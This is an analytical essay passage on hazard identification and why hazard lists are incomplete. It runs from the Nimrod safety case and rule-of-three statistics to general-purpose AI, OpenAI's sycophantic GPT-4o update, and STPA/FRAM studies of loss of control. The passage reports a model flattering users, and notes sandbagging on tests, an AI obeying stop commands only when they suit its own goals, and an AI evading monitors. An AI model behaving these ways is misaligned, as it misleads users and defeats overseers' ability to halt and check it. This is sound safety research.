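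The Nimrod case therefore went wrong at what should have been an easier kind of step, showing that a listed hazard was under control. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that nobody at the base that operated the aircraft had helped to write the case, and that few people there knew it existed. He still considered safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety.

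Developers often start on assurance when the design is nearly finished and changes are very expensive. Leveson argues that they are then under so much pressure not to find major problems that their goal becomes showing that the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among Leveson's objections: people who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, accept that this bias is a credible risk, but reject the idea that developers only write the case at the end. They are right that safety cases need not be written late, and the Nimrod was an extreme example, since its safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. But starting earlier does not remove the bias, because whoever writes a safety case still has a conclusion to defend.

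### Looking for reasons to doubt

One response is to make the search for objections part of the work. Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of assurance case that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, lets developers and reviewers attach a doubt to any part of the argument. In the process that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, the conclusion counts as unsupported until the team resolves the doubt. The team investigates and turns the doubt into a *defeater*, a specific reason why something in the argument may be wrong. The team can then refute the defeater, confirm it and change the argument or the system, or accept it as a *residual risk*, with written reasons why the likelihood and impact are tolerable.

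In one example, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order, and assumes that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer objects that a part may work now but soon wear out. The argument does not cover this case, so the electrician has to revise the claim to state how long the light should last.

*Eliminative argumentation*, which Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed from an idea of Francis Bacon's, bases the whole argument on this attitude. The team starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons why that might be true, and tries to refute each one. This partly answers Leveson's criticism, because the team has to look for danger from the start. But refuting every reason on the list proves the system safe only if the list is complete, so the team still needs a premise like statement 4.

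Putting numbers on the doubts does not remove the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a cautious rule under which the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. If engineers have a 1 per cent doubt about each of statements 1 to 3 and a 10 per cent doubt about statement 4, the total is 13 per cent, and most of it concerns hazards that nobody has named. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, oddly, deleting a branch of the argument raises the confidence calculated by such rules. They reply that the deletion leaves a logical gap, which the developers must repair. That works if somebody knows the branch is missing. If nobody thought of a hazard H4, there is no visible gap, and the only allowance for H4 is the 10 per cent that the engineers guessed.

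Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". A team can record "we may have missed a hazard" as a residual risk, but it has little basis for judging the likelihood and impact of something it cannot describe. To justify accepting that risk, the team needs protections that work against hazards it has not listed.

### Margins and barriers

One such protection is a safety margin. If the pressure tank in the *Fault Tree Handbook* could bear more than the highest pressure its pump can produce, the pump could not burst it, whether it kept running because of a stuck relay, an operator holding the button down, or a wiring fault that the analysts had left out. But a margin covers only causes that act through the same quantity, here pressure, and only up to a limit. A fire could still overheat the tank, and corrosion could use up the margin. The runaway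 at Moerdijk's sister plant went far beyond any margin in the design temperature of the Moerdijk reactors.

Containment limits the harm after something has gone wrong. At Three Mile Island, a strong building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material inside, even though the operators did not understand what was happening. Distance can also limit harm. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when by luck few workers were on site. Planners can provide some of the same protection deliberately by keeping homes and offices away from dangerous plants.

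Engineers who rely on a barrier still have to ask how it could fail. This is a narrower question than how the whole plant could fail, but the answer may also be incomplete. Leveson notes that Bhopal had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure had weakened them together. The operators had turned off the refrigeration. Extra safety devices can also introduce new hazards, as the indicator light did at Three Mile Island.

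### What does a clean record prove?

Another way to allow for unknown hazards is to run the system and count accidents, since an accident counts whether or not anyone had listed its cause. Suppose the chance of an accident is p in every hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of n hours without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level, set this chance to 5 per cent:

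(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the upper bound on the accident rate after 10,000 clean hours is about 3 in 10,000 per hour, or one accident every 3,300 hours. That rate would be far too high for an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby put the requirement for critical failures in commercial aircraft at about one in a billion per hour. To show this by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion clean hours, or more than 340,000 years.

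Regulators approve aircraft after far less testing because they have other reasons to trust the design. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults. After n hours without a critical failure, these engineers can expect about 10n more. If any fault causes failures at a constant rate, the chance of a critical failure in those 10n hours is at most about 3.6 per cent. It was at most 5 per cent before the test began, so nearly all the assurance comes from the engineers' initial confidence, which they based partly on a hazard analysis that may be incomplete.

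Staged exposure makes safety easier to assure. Regulators initially need assurance only for the first few aircraft over the first few months. If nothing goes wrong, that experience is evidence for allowing a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of initial testing might be enough under this approach. An unknown hazard that appears early also harms fewer people. But hazards that come with age or a new use can still appear after the fleet has grown.

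All these calculations assume that the conditions of use stay the same. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weak evidence of its safety because those conditions changed. The air force made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989, flew the aircraft harder from the late 1990s, and kept postponing its retirement. Hours flown before the aircraft had refuelling equipment were no evidence about the risk of a fire caused by refuelling.

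### Watching for what the analysis missed

Because conditions change, Leveson recommends that analysts write down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and that the operating company monitor them. Companies in the process industries often track leaks as a warning sign, but Leveson argues that leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before the major accidents of recent decades. At Moerdijk, the company could have monitored the assumption that the catalyst contained very little chromium(VI), and the manufacturer's new data sheet would then have triggered a review. This method can work without anyone foreseeing the accident, but somebody has to notice the assumption and write it down.

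ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, deals explicitly with unknown hazards. It covers harm from a driving system in which nothing has broken, such as when a car brakes hard because its camera system classifies a shadow as an obstacle. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They change the design to deal with the known hazardous scenarios, and use varied tests and road driving to discover unknown ones. They aim to make the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable, much as the Lewis group asked for reasonable assurance rather than a complete list.

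The rule of three also applies to this search. If a car covers a million representative kilometres without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the engineers can infer that such scenarios arise fewer than about three times per million kilometres, but not how many exist. There could be a thousand, each arising once in a billion kilometres. Together they would arise about once per million kilometres, and fixing each one would reduce that rate by only a thousandth.

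## What changes when the system is a general-purpose AI?

A *general-purpose AI* is a model that can do many kinds of task and that other people put to uses its developer did not specify. One person may ask it to draft a contract, and another may ask it whether to stop taking a medicine. A developer searching for unknown hazards therefore knows much less about how the product will be used than a carmaker, who at least knows that the car will be on a road.

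The methods engineers use elsewhere all start from something they already know about the system. FMEA needs parts with known ways of failing, HAZOP needs a design intent for each part, and an assurance case needs a stated use.

| Starting point | Self-driving car | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Carrying people on specified roads | Whatever users ask for |
| Design intent for each part | Brakes slow the car; cameras detect obstacles | A specification for the whole model, but none for the numbers inside it |
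| Known failure modes | Brakes wear; sensors get dirty | Few, and training can create new ones |
| Bounded environment | Certain roads, speeds and weather | Any conversation, and any software that someone connects |

The software that interprets a car's camera images also learns from data, so the contrast is not absolute. But engineers can test that software for one job.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why the third row is a problem. FMEA suits hardware, whose parts fail randomly, at rates engineers can measure. Ordinary software fails because of its design, so engineers try to prevent failures through rigorous design. Rigorous design helps less with machine learning, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

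### The case for a defined domain

Developers of self-driving cars write down an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf argues that general models have no operational design domain, and that the number of possible applications makes their risks "intractable" to evaluate.

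Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Her scheme starts with 17 application areas, such as law and human health. Analysts then consider the people involved, the ways they interact with the system, the groups it might disadvantage and the assets it could expose. This restores relative completeness, since a team can at least work through every category in its description.

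This is good advice for a hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes, but it is much harder for the company behind a public chatbot to follow. Engineers can program a car so that it drives itself only on approved roads, but a chatbot can tell what someone is using it for only from the text of the conversation. Other companies also adapt the same model for their own products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that this blurs the line between a system's producer and its user, and that there is no standard method for listing who depends on whom.

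### Can developers list capabilities instead of uses?

The leading developers have instead published safety frameworks that set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, then no use of the model can provide that help, and the developer does not have to list the uses. This is a good argument, and it resembles the Reactor Safety Study's argument from the physics of melting fuel.

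But the developer now needs a complete list of dangerous capabilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many frameworks concentrate on a few, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction and automating AI research. Some also cover tendencies such as deliberately doing badly on tests. The frameworks are less systematic about the tools and access that a model has once someone deploys it.

Tests can also miss capabilities that are on the list. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 per cent of independent attempts. A tester who makes 10 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of seeing a success, while a user who makes 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results too.

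Even perfect tests would miss harms that require no dangerous capability. Ziosi and colleagues give violations of fundamental rights as an example of a risk that a model's performance may not reveal. Once a model crosses a threshold, the argument no longer applies, so the developer has to rely on safeguards and ask again who will use the model and how they might get around those safeguards. Capability thresholds are useful for a few severe harms that depend on rare skills, but they cannot replace hazard identification.

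### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had checked the update before release.

| Check before release | Result |
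|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI's usual safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Despite the experts' unease, the company released the model because the numbers were favourable. It then monitored early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

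The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a hazard. Its staff had discussed it for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. This makes the case closer to the Nimrod, where the fire hazard was on the list, than to Moerdijk. But OpenAI had underestimated one use of ChatGPT, asking for deeply personal advice. It says it had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare use could involve a great many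 people.

No capability threshold would have stopped this release, because agreeing with people takes no special skill. A HAZOP might have caught the problem. The Model Spec provides a design intent for the model as a whole, and applying the guide word "more" to agreement describes the failure, which was that the model agreed more than intended. But the team would still have had to think to examine agreement.

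### What have the engineering methods found?

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reported that the leading developers did not describe in detail any structured method for identifying hazards. Mylius also reported using STPA to find causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They asked how the company might become unable to audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They set aside fault trees because these trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, whereas a company may lose control gradually. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes a clear design intent and no adversary, and FMEA because it examines parts one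 at a time. Like Leveson's, their objection to fault trees is a little too strong, but their objections to HAZOP and FMEA are fair.

They used three methods instead. The first, STECA, is a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as an early concept. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together a description of the company's controls from developers' published frameworks, other public documents and legislation, then looked for what was missing. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had nobody named to carry them out:

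- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI
- reporting incidents

The documents also name someone who can expand the AI's deployment, but nobody who can cut it back.

The STPA analysis identified delay as a problem. For example, the safety team may shut the agent down only after it has done damage, because a warning sat in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. The third method, FRAM, is used to find how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to danger even when nothing has failed. The FRAM analysis suggested that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may only confirm that the code does what the agent intended, instead of judging the code independently. And as the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, its own habits become the standard for checking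 its later work.

These findings are useful, but the gaps are in the public record, and a company may have put someone in charge without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues add that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately evades its monitors. The researchers had no operational data, so they could not check whether any of these hazards occur in practice.

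The analysis was easier because the setting was a defined domain of the sort Khlaaf recommends, with one company, one kind of work and a known staff. The study therefore shows that engineering methods can work on a general model in a particular job, but does not show that they can work on the model in all its uses.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also narrowed the problem in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They considered a person controlling a process that contains an AI, and compiled a table of ways in which control could fail, to help analysts think of possible failures in real systems. In one entry, the AI has its own goals and obeys a command to stop only when the command does not interfere with them. The study leaves out malicious people, AI systems that act as controllers, and interactions among several AI agents. Barrett and colleagues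 say that, to their knowledge, no method of hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard.

### How much does an AI risk taxonomy cover?

Developers can start from a published list of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects such lists. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 kinds. The average document covers 8 of these kinds, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7 per cent of the documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and 3 per cent mention the welfare of AI systems.

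So a developer who relies on one typical taxonomy will miss about two thirds of the 24 documented kinds of risk. The taxonomy could cover an even smaller share of all the kinds that exist, because the 24 include only those that someone has thought of.

The MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Many of the new entries must overlap with old ones, so this growth is a poor measure of how many new risks people are finding. The number of broad kinds of risk is more informative. It was 23 in December 2024, according to *Repository Updates* (2024), and has risen by only one since, although the researchers have added 18 documents. The broad outline may be nearly complete, but the researchers fit new entries into their existing scheme where they can, and the documents' writers read each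 other's work, so their agreement is weak evidence, as it was for the two defence contractors.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 kinds as a checklist before release. This is sensible, but OpenAI could not have worked out which test to write from a heading such as "overreliance and unsafe use". The repository also does not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness.

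### Where do the remedies assume completeness?

In Rushby's example of an assurance case, the whole argument depended on statement 4, that the listed hazards were the only ones. Each of the main remedies for AI relies on a similar premise.

*Red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, doesn't need a list of hazards at the start. Such open-ended testing can find hazards that nobody has named, as OpenAI's experts nearly did, but somebody has to act on a tester's vague unease. If the testers find nothing, the developer has to assume that they tried the sorts of things users will try. After 3,000 harmless conversations, the developer can infer by the rule of three that probably fewer than about one in a thousand is harmful, but only among conversations like the testers' own.

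Language models can take over some of the analysts' work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that a system with only 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They had GPT-4o generate both for an engineer to review. Two earlier studies found that at most about half of such outputs were correct, but they used models now far behind the best.

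Better models will probably make fewer mistakes and generate more scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, uses an example to argue that people could have anticipated many problems that seemed unforeseeable, and that language models can make this easier. But in the process that Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested, people still give the model the losses, hazards and control structure, so it can search thoroughly only within that description. If developers let the model write the description too, they have to trust that it won't overlook the same things they do, which is doubtful for a model trained on what people have written.

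Staged release lets real users reveal hazards while few people are exposed. OpenAI did this with its small trial, but the trial failed because the company measured whether users liked the model. People tend to like flattery, so the harm looked like success. A developer who relies on staged release assumes that any serious harm will show up in the measurements before the next stage. OpenAI has since said that it may add an earlier stage in which volunteers give direct feedback, which depends less on choosing the right measurement in advance.

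Incident reports come from actual harm, so they can include hazards that no analyst foresaw. But Ziosi and colleagues caution that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones. A slow harm, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, may never look like an incident.

Several researchers have proposed safety cases for AI. A developer whose case relies on capability tests has to claim that they have listed every capability that could lead to serious harm, and that the tests would have revealed each one. Slattery and colleagues suggest organising safety cases around their taxonomy, in which case the developer would have to claim that its 24 kinds of risk are enough. A safety case still depends on the list being complete, but it states that assumption explicitly, so reviewers can challenge it.

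### What does the law require developers to look for?

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Signatories must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a list of other systemic risks that the model might pose.

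The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that signatories will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must repeat the process until the risk is acceptable across all identified risks. As in Rushby's example, the claim covers only the risks that have been identified. Developers must search for risks under the code, but they can't use it to determine when they have found them all.

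California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". Counsel Stack's copy of the statute defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed type. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises the types as help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that an AI commits autonomously, and loss of control. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it.

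Developers must also publish a report on each new model that includes its intended uses, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses imminent danger. These incidents include tampering, loss of control, evasion of safeguards and catastrophic harm. The law thus gives developers a list they can finish, but it leaves out most of the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. An update like GPT-4o's would probably not count as a critical safety incident, even if the model had hundreds of millions of users.
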